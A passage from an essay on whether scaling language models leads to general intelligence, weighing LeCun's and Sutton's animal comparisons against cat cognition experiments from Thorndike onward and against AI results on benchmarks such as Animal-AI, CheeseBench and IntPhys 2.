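Bytes are also a poor measure of what there is to learn. An hour of looking at a kitchen wall delivers a great many bytes but little new information. LeCun replies that video must be redundant for self-supervised learning to work, because a network can only learn to predict what is partly predictable. He may be right, but then the number of bytes cannot be what matters. Children blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still learn to talk, reason and find their way about. Human intelligence therefore evidently does not depend on 10^14 bytes of video, though it may well depend on touch, hearing and handling things.

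For language, the comparison is reversed. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would have heard about 105 million by the age of four, which it calls a ludicrously high estimate. Qwen3 was trained on some 27 trillion words, about 250,000 times as many. This is good evidence that LLMs learn inefficiently, but weaker evidence about how skilled they can become, because an inefficient learner with enough data may still become very skilled. Many developers already train their models on pictures, sound and video too, and the byte count at least shows that plenty of video will be left when the text runs out.

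### Doubts from the field

Many AI researchers have agreed with LeCun's conclusion, though not necessarily with his calculations. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society based in the United States, surveyed its community for a March 2025 report. Of those who answered, 76 per cent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. According to The Decoder, the report listed long-term planning, continual learning and a human kind of memory for events among the things current systems lacked.

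The survey is a fair guide to academic opinion at the time. AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, of whom 67 per cent gave a university as their main affiliation and 19 per cent a corporate laboratory. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and only 31 per cent took the questions on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76 per cent may also come from fewer than 475 people. In *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested that opinion differs between universities and companies partly because people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies that use them. This could mean that academics are too pessimistic or that company researchers are too optimistic, and the survey cannot show which.

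Ilya Sutskever's doubts about scaling are harder to explain by that kind of sorting, because he did as much as anyone to make scaling work. He helped create AlexNet, the 2012 network that persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks, and was chief scientist of OpenAI before founding Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that 2020 to 2025 had been the age of scaling and that the field was now returning to an age of research. He said that text for pretraining was finite and that he did not believe a hundred times the scale would transform everything.

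Sutskever's main reason was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thought models were like the first, but more extreme. He said evolution might explain why people learn to see and walk so easily, but it can hardly have prepared them for programming. He concluded that people must have some better way of learning, which he thought machines could have too.

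Sutskever said he had ideas about what this was but could not discuss them freely, so he has given the public less of a design than LeCun has. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he clarified a few days later that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing.

### What changed in 2026

The improvements continued. In 2026, Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* found little hard evidence that scaling would soon stop working, and described models that carry out many long, complicated tasks without supervision. Then came the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years.

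The proof counts heavily against the idea that LLMs cannot really reason, at least in mathematics. It also weakens Sutskever's comparison with the over-practised student, because however many solved problems a student practises, they won't include the answer to an unsolved one. In the AAAI survey, 62 per cent of the people who answered its questions on reasoning thought that human-level reasoning would need at least half of its techniques to come from symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. The proof counts against that view too. Lean, which checked the proof, is a symbolic system, but a language model and a mathematician came up with the proof.

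It is less clear whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis vindicates scaling. LeCun said that *just* scaling up LLMs would not be enough, and the proof did not come from just enlarging GPT-4. Developers also added reinforcement learning, tools and long chains of reasoning. Supporters of scaling can reply that none of these needed a theory of intelligence, so the result is as prosaic as Christiano expected. But that reply risks making "scaling" mean whatever worked. A laboratory's forecasts can test the claim only if the laboratory also states what its current methods include.

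Mathematics also suits the recipe unusually well. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that thousands of copies of a model can attempt it at once from the same starting point. Proofs and programming tasks can be copied freely, but a thousand agents cannot practise buying things on Amazon's website, because Amazon would notice and block them. Engineers can build imitation websites for practice, but this takes a lot of labour, which the essay gives as one reason models have been slower to master ordinary computer use than mathematics. Many jobs are even harder to copy, because nobody can restart a negotiation or a school year a thousand times.

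### Learning on the job

The proof barely addresses continual learning. If a user spends an afternoon teaching a released model how her company's accounts work, the model's parameters don't change, and the lesson is stored only in the conversation and in any notes the harness keeps. A new employee would know the accounts better by the end of the year, but in a new conversation without those notes, the model would have to be taught again from scratch.

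Continuing to train the model does not solve this, because of two problems that Sutton's group and others have studied: catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old, and loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less able to learn. Brains seem to avoid the forgetting, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, because the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and largely apart from one another, while the neocortex changes slowly. LLMs have no counterpart to the hippocampus inside the network. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with his group's methods, but nobody has yet shown this at the scale of a leading LLM.

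Some researchers think the problem can be avoided. A model can learn a good deal from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, without any change to its parameters. A large enough window could hold everything an employee picks up in the first six months. Someone who heard or read 150 words a minute through an eight-hour day would take in about 9 million words, or roughly 12 million tokens, in 125 working days. In 2025, several companies' models could accept 1 million tokens. Storing the words would also not be enough, because an experienced bookkeeper does not reread six months of conversations before each entry.

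Researchers in the laboratories were optimistic about continual learning at the start of 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in August 2025 that it might prove easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that somebody would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Supporters of the recipe seldom make forecasts like Douglas's, which names both an ability and a date. A fair test would be to give a released model an unfamiliar job for several months, then take away its notes and measure how much it had improved.

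## What can a cat learn, and why is it used as a yardstick?

A cat learns throughout its life, while a language model's parameters usually stay fixed once its developers release it. LeCun and Sutton both use animals to explain what language models lack, but they disagree about how animals learn. LeCun also credits cats with more ability than experimenters have found.

### Why start with an animal?

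In the February 2024 interview reprinted by Language Log, LeCun said that a cat can remember, understand the physical world, plan complex actions and reason a little, "much better than the biggest LLMs". In 2022 he had told ZDNET, in *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, that machines had less common sense than a cat, and asked, "So, why don't we start there?" Brodsky reports in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that LeCun added rats to the comparison at a summit in Paris in early 2025. In July 2026 he repeated that no robot was nearly as smart as a house cat.

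Sutton prefers the squirrel as a yardstick. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and he called language "a small veneer on the surface".

Both men assume that language is a late addition to abilities that animals already had. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known case for this in 1988. He noticed that computers could play draughts like an adult but could not see or move about as well as a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution having spent hundreds of millions of years on seeing and moving, and very little time on abstract thought. We find seeing easy only because our brains are so good at it. LeCun appealed to this idea, known as Moravec's paradox, in Paris.

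How long evolution took is weak evidence of how hard something is to build. Many mammals have had sharp senses and quick feet for tens of millions of years, but only the human line, as far as anyone knows, developed full language. The last step may therefore have been short but very unlikely. It may also have added more than Sutton thinks. Patel put to him the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that nobody could work out alone how to find, kill and safely eat a seal in the Arctic, so people copy their elders and make small improvements. Sutton accepted this account but thought copying was a small addition to basic trial and error.

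The step from animal to human intelligence may be a small change to the brain, but it produced all the knowledge that no single person could have discovered. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Brodsky that humanity took tens of thousands of years to get from images on the retina to the equations of electromagnetism. A machine with all of a squirrel's abilities would still have to make those discoveries, while a language model starts with the written results.

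Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, rejects the comparison for a different reason. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), he replied to Sutton that companies training language models are "summoning ghosts", imperfect copies of humanity distilled from its documents, rather than building animals. He thought later training might make these systems more like animals, or the two might stay as different as birds and aeroplanes. If he is right, a language model could become extremely useful without passing through a cat-like stage, and LeCun's claim that cat-level AI must come before human-level AI would be false. Karpathy still thought animals were a good source of ideas, such as curiosity and play.

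### Thorndike's puzzle boxes

In the 1890s, much of the evidence that cats were clever came from stories their owners sent in. Edward Thorndike, a graduate student at Columbia University, wanted measurements. He put hungry cats, all but one of them less than a year old, into crates about 50 centimetres long and left food in sight outside. A cat could open the door with a simple act, such as pulling a wire loop, turning a wooden button or pressing a lever. Thorndike timed each escape and then put the cat back for another trial.

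On its first trial a cat would typically squeeze, bite and claw at everything until it happened to hit the loop. Cat 12 took 160 seconds to get out of the simplest box, then 30, 90 and 60 seconds on the next three trials. It averaged less than 7 seconds over its last four trials. By then it had escaped 24 times and spent a total of about ten minutes in the box.

Thorndike thought the gradual fall in these times showed that the cats were not reasoning. A cat that suddenly understood the loop should have been quick from then on, but most of the cats improved slowly and unevenly. One of the harder boxes had a thumb latch that a cat had to press while pushing the door. Cat 1 opened it in 50 seconds on its fourth trial, took 15 minutes on the fifth, and failed on the sixth. Five of the eight cats never mastered it. In 1898 Thorndike published his conclusion that success gradually "stamps in" whichever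 movement led to it, while the useless movements die out. Reinforcement learning, Sutton's field, grew partly from this idea.

In another box, Thorndike opened the door himself whenever a cat licked or scratched itself. Cats learned this too, though licking has no physical connection with a door. Over time their licks shrank to a quick turn of the head. If Thorndike kept the door shut after a lick, the cat did not lick again at once, whereas a cat that pressed a lever without success did press again. He could not explain the difference. The cats may have had some sense that levers, unlike licks, move doors, or licking may just be harder to produce on demand.

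The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler later objected that the boxes gave cats little chance to show understanding, because much of the machinery was hidden from them. This is a fair criticism of some boxes, such as one where the string from the loop to the bolt ran outside, out of the cat's sight. It is less convincing for the button, which was in plain view but which cats still turned by accident at first. Even so, Thorndike's evidence shows only that cats did not reason their way out of these particular boxes.

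The boxes also give some idea of how a cat's earlier learning helps it with new problems. After escaping from six or eight boxes, a cat clawed more at loose objects and wasted less time biting the bars. Thorndike thought it also paid more attention to what it was doing, which he was willing to call a change in its degree of intelligence. He had too few cats to measure the effect well, but it means that the number of trials a cat needs to learn to press a lever depends on what it has learned before.

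### Learning or saying hello?

Edwin Guthrie and George Horton of the University of Washington built a puzzle box with a glass front and a pole on the floor. A cat that moved the pole opened the door, and a camera photographed the cat's position at that moment. Improbable Research (2016) dates their film of the experiment to 1937 or 1938, and their book followed in 1946. They studied about 800 escapes. Many cats moved the pole by rubbing against it, and a cat often made almost exactly the same movement time after time.

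Guthrie thought this supported his theory that an animal in a familiar situation repeats whatever it did last time, without needing a reward to reinforce it. In the film, a small tabby called Cat A rubs the pole and gets out fairly reliably by its fifteenth run, but Cinema Cats' *Cats in a Puzzle Box (1946)* says it is difficult to tell whether the cat knows that rubbing the pole opens the door.

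In 1979 Bruce Moore and Susan Stuttard found a simpler explanation when they put cats in a similar box but gave them no reward for moving the pole. The cats rubbed against it in the same stereotyped way as long as they could see a person. Cats greet people and other cats by rubbing against them, and a cat that can't reach the person will often rub against a nearby object instead. Guthrie and Horton had been sitting in front of the box, and much of the behaviour they had taken for learning was the cats greeting them.

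Thorndike's main result still holds despite this, because cats do not greet people by pulling wire loops, and his cats became much faster at it. But Moore and Stuttard published their simple check 33 years after Guthrie and Horton's book. A cat that escapes from a box may have learned how, or it may be behaving as cats normally do.

### Hidden objects, strings and noises

LeCun's claim that a cat understands the physical world combines several claims, and cats do well on tests of only some of them. One is that cats have object permanence, the knowledge that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. Experimenters test this by letting a cat watch a toy disappear behind one of several screens, and cats usually go to the right one. In 2006 Sylvain Fiset and François Doré made cats wait before searching, and found that accuracy fell quickly during the first 30 seconds but was still above chance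 after a minute.

Cats do much worse if the toy moves while it is hidden. The experimenter puts the toy in a small container, takes the container behind a screen, secretly leaves the toy there and shows the cat the empty container. A child of about two can work out that the toy is behind the screen, but Doré found that cats tend to search where they last saw it. This is an odd situation for a hunter, because prey doesn't normally move around inside a container. In 1992, Claude Dumas designed a more natural test in which the cat watched the object through a transparent panel, then lost sight of it while walking round an opaque one to reach it. Cats did better on this test than on the one with the container.

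Other memory tests give quite different results. David McVea and Keir Pearson of the University of Alberta stopped cats mid-walk, when their front legs had stepped over an obstacle but their back legs had not. They distracted the cats with food and quietly lowered the obstacle out of the way. When the cats walked on, as much as ten minutes later, they still lifted their back legs high enough to clear it. The memory faded much sooner if a cat had only seen the obstacle but not yet stepped over it. LeCun is therefore right that cats remember, but how long they remember depends on what they have to remember and what they were doing at the time.

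In 2009 the psychologist Britta Osthaus and her colleagues tested whether 15 cats understood that pulling a string moves whatever is tied to the other end. They put food under a plastic screen, where the cats could see it but could get it only by pulling a string (Los Angeles Times, 2009). All the cats succeeded with a single string. With two parallel strings, only one of which had food attached, no cat consistently chose the right one. When the two strings crossed, one cat consistently chose the wrong one and the rest chose at random.

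The crossed strings matter because a cat could pass the parallel test by pulling the string end nearest the food, a rule that fails when the strings cross. These cats failed even the parallel test, so there is no sign that they were following the connection between the string and the food. But Scientific American's *What's going on in your cat's head* points out that cats may just love pulling string. A cat that enjoys pulling both strings has little reason to choose carefully, so its choices would look random whether or not it understood the connection.

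Cats did better with sounds. In *There's no ball without noise* (2016), Saho Takagi and colleagues at Kyoto University tested whether cats expect a rattling container to hold something. They studied 30 cats, some from homes and some from the city's cat cafes, according to Cosmos' *Cats use basic physics to home in on hiding prey*. An experimenter shook a container, which either rattled or was silent, and then turned it over. In some trials the result matched the sound, with a ball falling after a rattle or nothing falling after silence. In others, a silent container dropped a ball or a rattling one dropped nothing. Psychologists use this method with babies, who tend to look longer at events they did not expect.

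The cats looked longer at a container while it rattled, and on the whole they looked longer at the impossible outcomes. Takagi and colleagues concluded that cats use a causal rule to predict an object from its noise. Why Evolution Is True's *Do cats understand the laws of physics?* (2016) points out a weakness in the results: the cats examined the container for about as long after one of the possible outcomes as after one of the impossible ones. In that possible outcome, a rattling box released a ball, which might interest a cat even if the cat had predicted it. Looking time therefore measures both surprise and appeal. There is some evidence for a causal rule, but it is modest, and cats would be expected to be good at hearing prey they cannot see.

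Takagi's group has also found that cats can learn a good deal from one or two experiences. In a 2017 experiment, cats visited four containers, two of which held food, and ate from only one. When they came back unexpectedly 15 minutes later, they tended to go first to the container whose food they had left. They could not have been repeating a rewarded action, because they had never eaten from that container. In 2024 the group showed cats two cartoon pictures, each paired with a made-up word in a human voice. After a few short showings, the researchers swapped the words in some trials, and the cats looked at the screen longer in those trials. The swap made no clear difference when the researchers used mechanical sounds instead of words. The cats had noticed which word went with which picture, which requires far less than knowing that a word is a name for something.

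Planning is the least tested item on LeCun's list. Stalking prey and choosing routes along fences don't show that cats plan, because an animal can do both by reacting to what it sees at each moment. To show planning, an experimenter would need a task in which the first step makes sense only because of a later one. Thorndike used something like this, a box that took three separate acts to open, and his cats often repeated an act they had already done.

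### Do kittens learn by watching?

LeCun and Sutton agree that animals are important but draw opposite conclusions from them. LeCun told ZDNET that we learn mostly "by observing" and not by acting, though he added that action is essential. Sutton told Patel that animals learn by prediction and by trial and error, and that psychologists know of no basic process of imitation. Experimenters have tested parts of both claims on kittens.

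In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the best-known of these experiments. They raised most of their kittens in darkness until the age of 8 to 12 weeks, then gave them three hours of light a day inside a striped drum. They attached two kittens at a time to opposite ends of a bar that turned on a central post. One walked around in a harness, pulling the other in a small gondola. Both saw much the same moving stripes, but only the walking kitten caused the movement by its own steps. The kittens spent the rest of the day in the dark with their mothers and littermates, where they could all walk about.

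After about 30 hours of this, the active kittens, but not the passive ones, stretched out their paws when someone lowered them toward a surface, as normal kittens do. Held and Hein then placed the kittens on a narrow bridge with a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other, both covered with glass. The active kittens always stepped down on the shallow side, while the passive ones chose either side. The passive kittens had been able to see and to walk, but they had never seen the effects of their own walking.

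This is strong evidence that watching is not enough, but weaker evidence against LeCun's claim, which is about where most learning comes from. Held and Hein tested only whether kittens could use sight to guide their movements, so the passive ones might have learned a great deal about shapes and motion that these tests could not detect. The passive kittens also recovered after two days of moving freely in a lighted room. That would fit the idea that an animal learns mostly by watching and then needs a little action to use what it has learned, as V-JEPA 2 did with a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot recordings. But the experiment had no group of kittens that moved freely after seeing nothing, so its results can't show how much the earlier watching helped.

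Richard Walk and his colleagues later questioned whether movement was the important difference, since a kitten in a gondola with only stripes to look at may stop paying attention. Walk's group kept some dark-raised kittens from walking about but gave them toy cars to watch, and these kittens learned to avoid the deep side. This suggests that attention can sometimes make up for a lack of movement, which is more favorable to LeCun's position.

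Kittens can also learn from watching other cats, although Thorndike found that his cats gained nothing from seeing another cat escape. In 1969, Phyllis Chesler let kittens watch an adult cat press a lever for food when a light came on. Kittens that watched their mothers learned the task sooner than those that watched an unfamiliar cat, and kittens left to trial and error never learned it. Sutton's claim is too strong if he means that animals learn nothing from watching others. He could reply that the kittens learned only that the lever was worth attention, and worked out the rest by trying.

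Sutton's claim about supervised learning, in which a teacher supplies the correct action, is better supported. Karpathy agrees with him, noting that animals may see demonstrations but nobody moves their limbs for them. When Thorndike took cats that had failed to work a latch and pressed it down with their paws, they still did not learn to work it.

### Evolution's share of the work

Cat 12 learned quickly in its ten minutes in the box partly because it already wanted to get out and naturally clawed at loose objects. Thorndike found that cats learned most easily when the solution was close to something they would do by instinct. They learned almost at once to claw in a string from outside the box, but were slower with the button, which they tended to turn while trying to do something else.

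The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that most animal behaviour depends far more on inheritance than AI researchers usually suppose. Animals have little time to learn before they must feed themselves and avoid being eaten, so evolution favours those born with much of what they need. Karpathy gives the example of a newborn zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. If it had to start with random movements, as an untrained reinforcement learning program does, it would soon die. Karpathy thinks much of what people call learning in young animals is maturation, brain development largely set by genes.

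On this view, training a language model on text is more like evolution than like a kitten's childhood. Karpathy calls it "our crappy evolution", a practical way to avoid starting from scratch. A fair comparison of learning speed would then leave out the trillions of words the model was trained on, and compare Cat 12's 24 trials with the number of examples the trained model needs to learn a new task.

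There is a limit to how much a cat can inherit, which Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. Using LeCun's figures of 800 million neurons with 2,000 synapses each, a cat's brain has 1.6 trillion connections. Picking out one neuron among 800 million takes about 30 bits, so a full list of where the connections lead would need:

1.6 × 10^12 connections × 30 bits ≈ 4.8 × 10^13 bits

A cat's genome has roughly 2.5 billion letters. Each letter is one of four possibilities and so carries two bits, for a total of about 5 × 10^9 bits. A list of the brain's connections would be nearly 10,000 times too long to fit, even if the genome described nothing else. Genes must therefore supply general rules for growing a brain, such as which types of cell connect to which, and leave many of the details to development and experience.

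In *Andrej Karpathy*, the interviewer, Patel, used a similar point to argue that evolution provides a way of acquiring knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. Karpathy largely agreed, but thought that training on text gives a model both facts and general methods for solving problems. What a kitten inherits is still far more compact than what a language model gets from its first stage of training. A model with 175 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 350 gigabytes, more than 500 times as much as a cat's genome.

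A kitten does not inherit all its abilities, either. Unlike a zebra, it is born with its eyes shut and can barely crawl, and Held and Hein's passive kittens could not judge a drop at an age when normal kittens can. No ancestor of Thorndike's cats had needed to lick itself to open a door, but evolution had given those cats the ability to connect an arbitrary act with its result within a few dozen trials.

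### What would count as cat-level?

"Cat-level" could mean that a machine has the skills of an adult cat, such as leaping onto a shelf or catching a mouse, with no limit on how much training it gets. Or it could mean that a machine with an ordinary amount of preparation learns an unfamiliar task in as few trials as a cat, which is closer to what LeCun asked for in October 2023. A still stricter reading would require the machine to start with no more than a kitten inherits and reach the same abilities from the same few months of seeing and moving. A robot that meets the first standard might never be able to meet the third.

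The second is the easiest to make precise. For example, testers could put a robot that has never seen a puzzle box into each of Thorndike's, give it as many trials as his cats had, and compare the times. The builders would have to state what the robot had practised beforehand, because Thorndike's experienced cats had an advantage. They would also need to give it a reason to escape and limbs that could reach the loop. A robot that passed would have matched cats only at learning to open boxes, not at hunting or remembering where it left food.

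Researchers have not agreed on any such test, and LeCun did not name a task and a score in any of the statements above. One difficulty is that small changes in equipment can change how clever a cat appears. In 2018 Katarzyna Bobrowicz and Mathias Osvath gave cats a task already used with many species. The animal sees food inside a transparent cylinder and has to go round to the open end instead of bumping into the front. The cats did as well as great apes with large cylinders but significantly worse with smaller ones. An AI developer could therefore make a robot look better or worse than a cat by choosing the size of the cylinder.

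Cats also differ from one another, as the eight in the latch box did, so a pass mark would have to specify an average cat or a good one. A deeper objection is that cats evolved to meet their own needs. The *Review Of "Animal Intelligence"* (2000), which discusses a reissue of Thorndike's work, dismisses that work as a "futile effort to rank animals on a single scale of intelligence". This is a good objection to speaking of a single cat level, but it is unfair to Thorndike. He thought dogs were generally brighter than cats, but he also wrote that such rankings mattered less than people supposed and that psychologists should study attention, memory and activity separately.

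Thorndike also came closer to supplying the missing standard than anyone has since. He presented his learning curves as a measure of what an average cat can do, and invited owners who thought their pets were brilliant to test the animals in the same boxes. He offered to send photographs of the boxes so the owners could build exact copies.

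## How well do machines do what animals do?

In 2019 a group of AI researchers and psychologists, mostly in London and Cambridge, rebuilt dozens of animal experiments inside a video game, including some of Thorndike's. They asked AI developers to enter programs that could solve the tasks.

### The Animal-AI Olympics

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes the game, in which a program controls a ball with a single camera. The ball can roll and turn inside a fenced arena but cannot jump or grasp. Smaller coloured balls stand in for food. A green one earns points and ends the test, a yellow one earns points without ending it, and a red one loses points and ends it. The program also loses points as time passes. Experimenters can use walls, ramps, tunnels and boxes to build versions of many tests that psychologists have given to animals.

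The organisers kept their tests secret because a program can do very well on problems like those it practised on without having learned anything more general. Beyret and colleagues showed this with mazes. They trained one program on small square mazes and another only on arenas with walls placed at random. On new square mazes of the same size, the first program succeeded 99 per cent of the time and the second 64 per cent. On circular mazes, which neither had trained on, they succeeded 41 and 39 per cent of the time, so the first program's practice on square mazes had taught it almost nothing about finding its way through mazes of another shape.

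Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020) report in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* that sixty teams entered the competition. The teams had four months and could build any practice arenas they liked, but learned only how many of the 900 hidden tests their program had passed. Most used reinforcement learning. The winner, Denys Makoviichuk, designed his practice arenas by hand, watched what his program got wrong and adjusted the training. He also gave it a small reward for moving upwards to make it seek out ramps, so its skill with ramps came partly from his design.

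Crosby and colleagues also wrote a simple program for comparison. It only steered toward the colours of food and away from the colours of danger.

| Type of test | Colour-following program | Best entry |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two visible arms of a maze | 72.5% | 88.4% |
| Choosing the larger amount of food | 41.1% | 50.0% |
| Food that falls or rests on something | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Going round a barrier to reach food | 0% | 31.1% |
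| Working out where unseen food must be | 0% | 25.9% |
| Finding food that has moved out of sight | 0% | 25.6% |
| Using objects as tools | 0.8% | 9.5% |

The 50 per cent for choosing the larger amount is poor evidence of a sense of number, because a simple program that follows colours achieved most of that score. The 31 per cent for detours is more informative, since an entry can't pass those tests by heading straight for the food. On the tests with falling food, the entries that beat the simple program overall averaged only 30.6 per cent, which was below its score. Many of them ignored any food in the top half of the picture, presumably because food had always been on the ground during practice. We can therefore tell little from their low scores about whether they could have learned how things fall.

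Entrants passed every test in a few groups, such as those with food in plain view and those in T-shaped mazes. On the remakes of Thorndike's boxes, the best score was 9 out of 18 and the top ten teams averaged 27 per cent, according to the organisers' results page, Animal-AI Olympics. Nobody has tested cats in the simulated boxes, so these scores are not directly comparable with Thorndike's.

### Children and language models in the same arena

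People can play the game, which allows a fairer comparison. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged 6 to 10, who played 40 of the tests online, with 30 of the competition programs. On average the children earned 61 per cent of the available points and the programs 34 per cent. The best program earned 49 per cent. The two groups were level only on the two easiest sets of tests, which involved rolling up to food and choosing between rewards. Both groups did badly on the tests that involved using tools.

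The children had twice as long for each test, because of differences in reaction times and screens, and that must account for some of the gap. But when the designers changed the colours of the floor and walls, which had nothing to do with the task, the programs did markedly worse at simply reaching food, while the children had no such trouble. The extra time can hardly explain that difference.

Beyret and colleagues had said that people score close to 100 per cent, but these children's average was below the pass mark, although at least six of them passed each test. The controls may have been part of the difficulty, since the children's patterns of scores were related to how often they played games with a joystick.

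In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave the same 40 tests to three language models that accept images: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model received an image of the arena and replied with a short script, such as one to turn 90 degrees and go forward ten steps. The game ran the script and sent back one new image. The models passed some of the easiest tests and very few of the hard ones, and the children did better throughout. Showing the models a worked example made no consistent difference.

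Mecattaf and colleagues note that having to act through scripts may have lowered the models' scores considerably. A model that turned to face the opposite way would miss any food it passed halfway through, because it received no image until the turn was over. Models often aimed slightly off, rolled past the food and had to try again, and they could send at most 30 scripts. A child who saw the arena only once every few seconds would also have struggled. These models are more than two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to how the best models of late 2026 would perform in the arena.

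### Mazes for mice, drawn in text

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) gave newer models a different set of animal tests, turning nine standard experiments on rats and mice into small maps made of typed characters. In one, the animal has to collect food from four arms of an eight-armed maze without going back to an arm it has emptied. In another, it has to cross to the other side of a box when a signal warns of a shock. The models received the same general instructions every time and had to discover the goal from the rewards. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7 per cent of trials on average, compared with 78.9 per cent for rodents and 38 per cent for a program that moved at random.

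These results don't establish that language models have overtaken mice. No mice took these tests, so Bugaud estimated the rodent scores from published learning curves for the original experiments, after deciding what would count as a success. He advises readers to treat them as rough reference points. The scoring also favours the models, because each saw three versions of every map and the headline figure uses whichever version it did best on, in only ten trials apiece. Using the plain overhead map alone lowers the scores by roughly 5 to 15 points, which would put Claude between 72 and 82 per cent, quite possibly below the rodents.

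The maps also remove much of what makes the tests hard for an animal. In the water maze, a mouse must remember landmarks to find a platform hidden under cloudy water, whereas the map shows the platform as a symbol.

The results for memory are harder to dismiss. With notes limited to 500 characters, Claude Opus 4.7 passed every trial in the eight-armed maze, while none of the smaller, freely downloadable models passed more than 10 per cent. But most of the leading models avoided the shock in only 10 to 40 per cent of trials. A simple reinforcement learning program that kept a table of what had worked scored 100 per cent on the shock test but failed every maze that required finding the way, whereas a rat can do both kinds of task.

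### Surprise as a test of knowledge

A program may fail in an arena because it steers badly, even if it can predict how objects behave. Psychologists have the same problem with babies and get round it by measuring surprise, a method called violation of expectation. In a typical test, a ball rolls behind a screen and either comes out on the other side or never reappears. Takagi's group also measured surprise when it timed how long cats looked at the rattling containers.

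A program that predicts video has no gaze to time, but its prediction error can do the same job:

surprise = average distance between what the program predicted and what the video showed

The tester runs the program on two videos that match except that one shows an impossible event. The program scores a point if its surprise is higher for the impossible one, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The videos must match because a busy street is harder to predict than an empty room, whether or not anything impossible happens.

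In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), researchers at Meta tried this on V-JEPA, the model that learned by predicting summaries of hidden parts of videos. On a test called IntPhys, it picked out the impossible video in 98 per cent of pairs, though nobody had trained it on the test or taught it any physics. This is good evidence for LeCun's claim that a machine can learn some rules of the physical world by watching.

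The scenes in IntPhys were very plain, however. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) has 1,416 more realistic videos, many with a moving camera. They test whether a program expects objects to persist when out of sight, keep their shape, move without jumping from place to place, and block one another. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball bounces off a brick in one video and rolls straight through it in another. The other two videos show the same paths without the brick, which makes the straight path possible and the bounce impossible. A program therefore can't pass by always treating one kind of path as odd.

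| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, answers kept private |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos (video generator) | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (language model) | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The private set has 344 videos, and random guessing would usually score between 45 and 55 per cent on it, so V-JEPA 2 did barely better than chance. The older V-JEPA fell from 98 per cent to near chance when the scenes became more natural, so its high score cannot have shown a general understanding of objects.

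Memory may explain part of the drop. Bordes and colleagues gave the predictive models short windows, typically 16 to 32 frames, and objects in IntPhys 2 stay hidden for longer than in the earlier tests. A model that has lost all trace of a hidden object can't register an error when the object fails to reappear. This is an important limitation, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model has failed to learn physics.

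Work in 2026 has raised the scores only a little. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal summaries of several video models, to test whether the summaries held the answer even if prediction error did not reveal it. All the models scored between about 55 and 68 per cent on IntPhys 2. A similar check on V-JEPA 2 in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) told possible videos from impossible ones about 58 per cent of the time, but distinguished four kinds of visual appearance 98 per cent of the time. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports that on another test, GRASP, the original V-JEPA scored 50.7 per cent and a newer related model scored 57.8. The newer model did best at object permanence, with 70 per cent.

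*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) describes a weakness in this method. Testers usually average surprise over most of the picture and many frames, so a high score may come from a flickering shadow rather than the missing ball. The clearest positive results come from simple settings. For example, Maes and colleagues made objects jump to a random place in three simulated settings, and LeWorldModel's error rose.

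Language models that take in video have similar trouble. In *QuantiPhy*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked them for numerical answers about moving objects and found that they relied more on facts memorised in training than on the video. In *CogGym* (2026), which repeats 258 psychology experiments with 50 models, the best model accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in people's answers for text but only 43 per cent for video. The answers of one half of the human participants predicted the other half's at over 90 per cent in both cases.

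### Bees against an image classifier

These tests provide little evidence of how quickly machines learn compared with animals. In *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, Eleni Shor tried to make that comparison for one task, recognising a kind of picture from very few examples.

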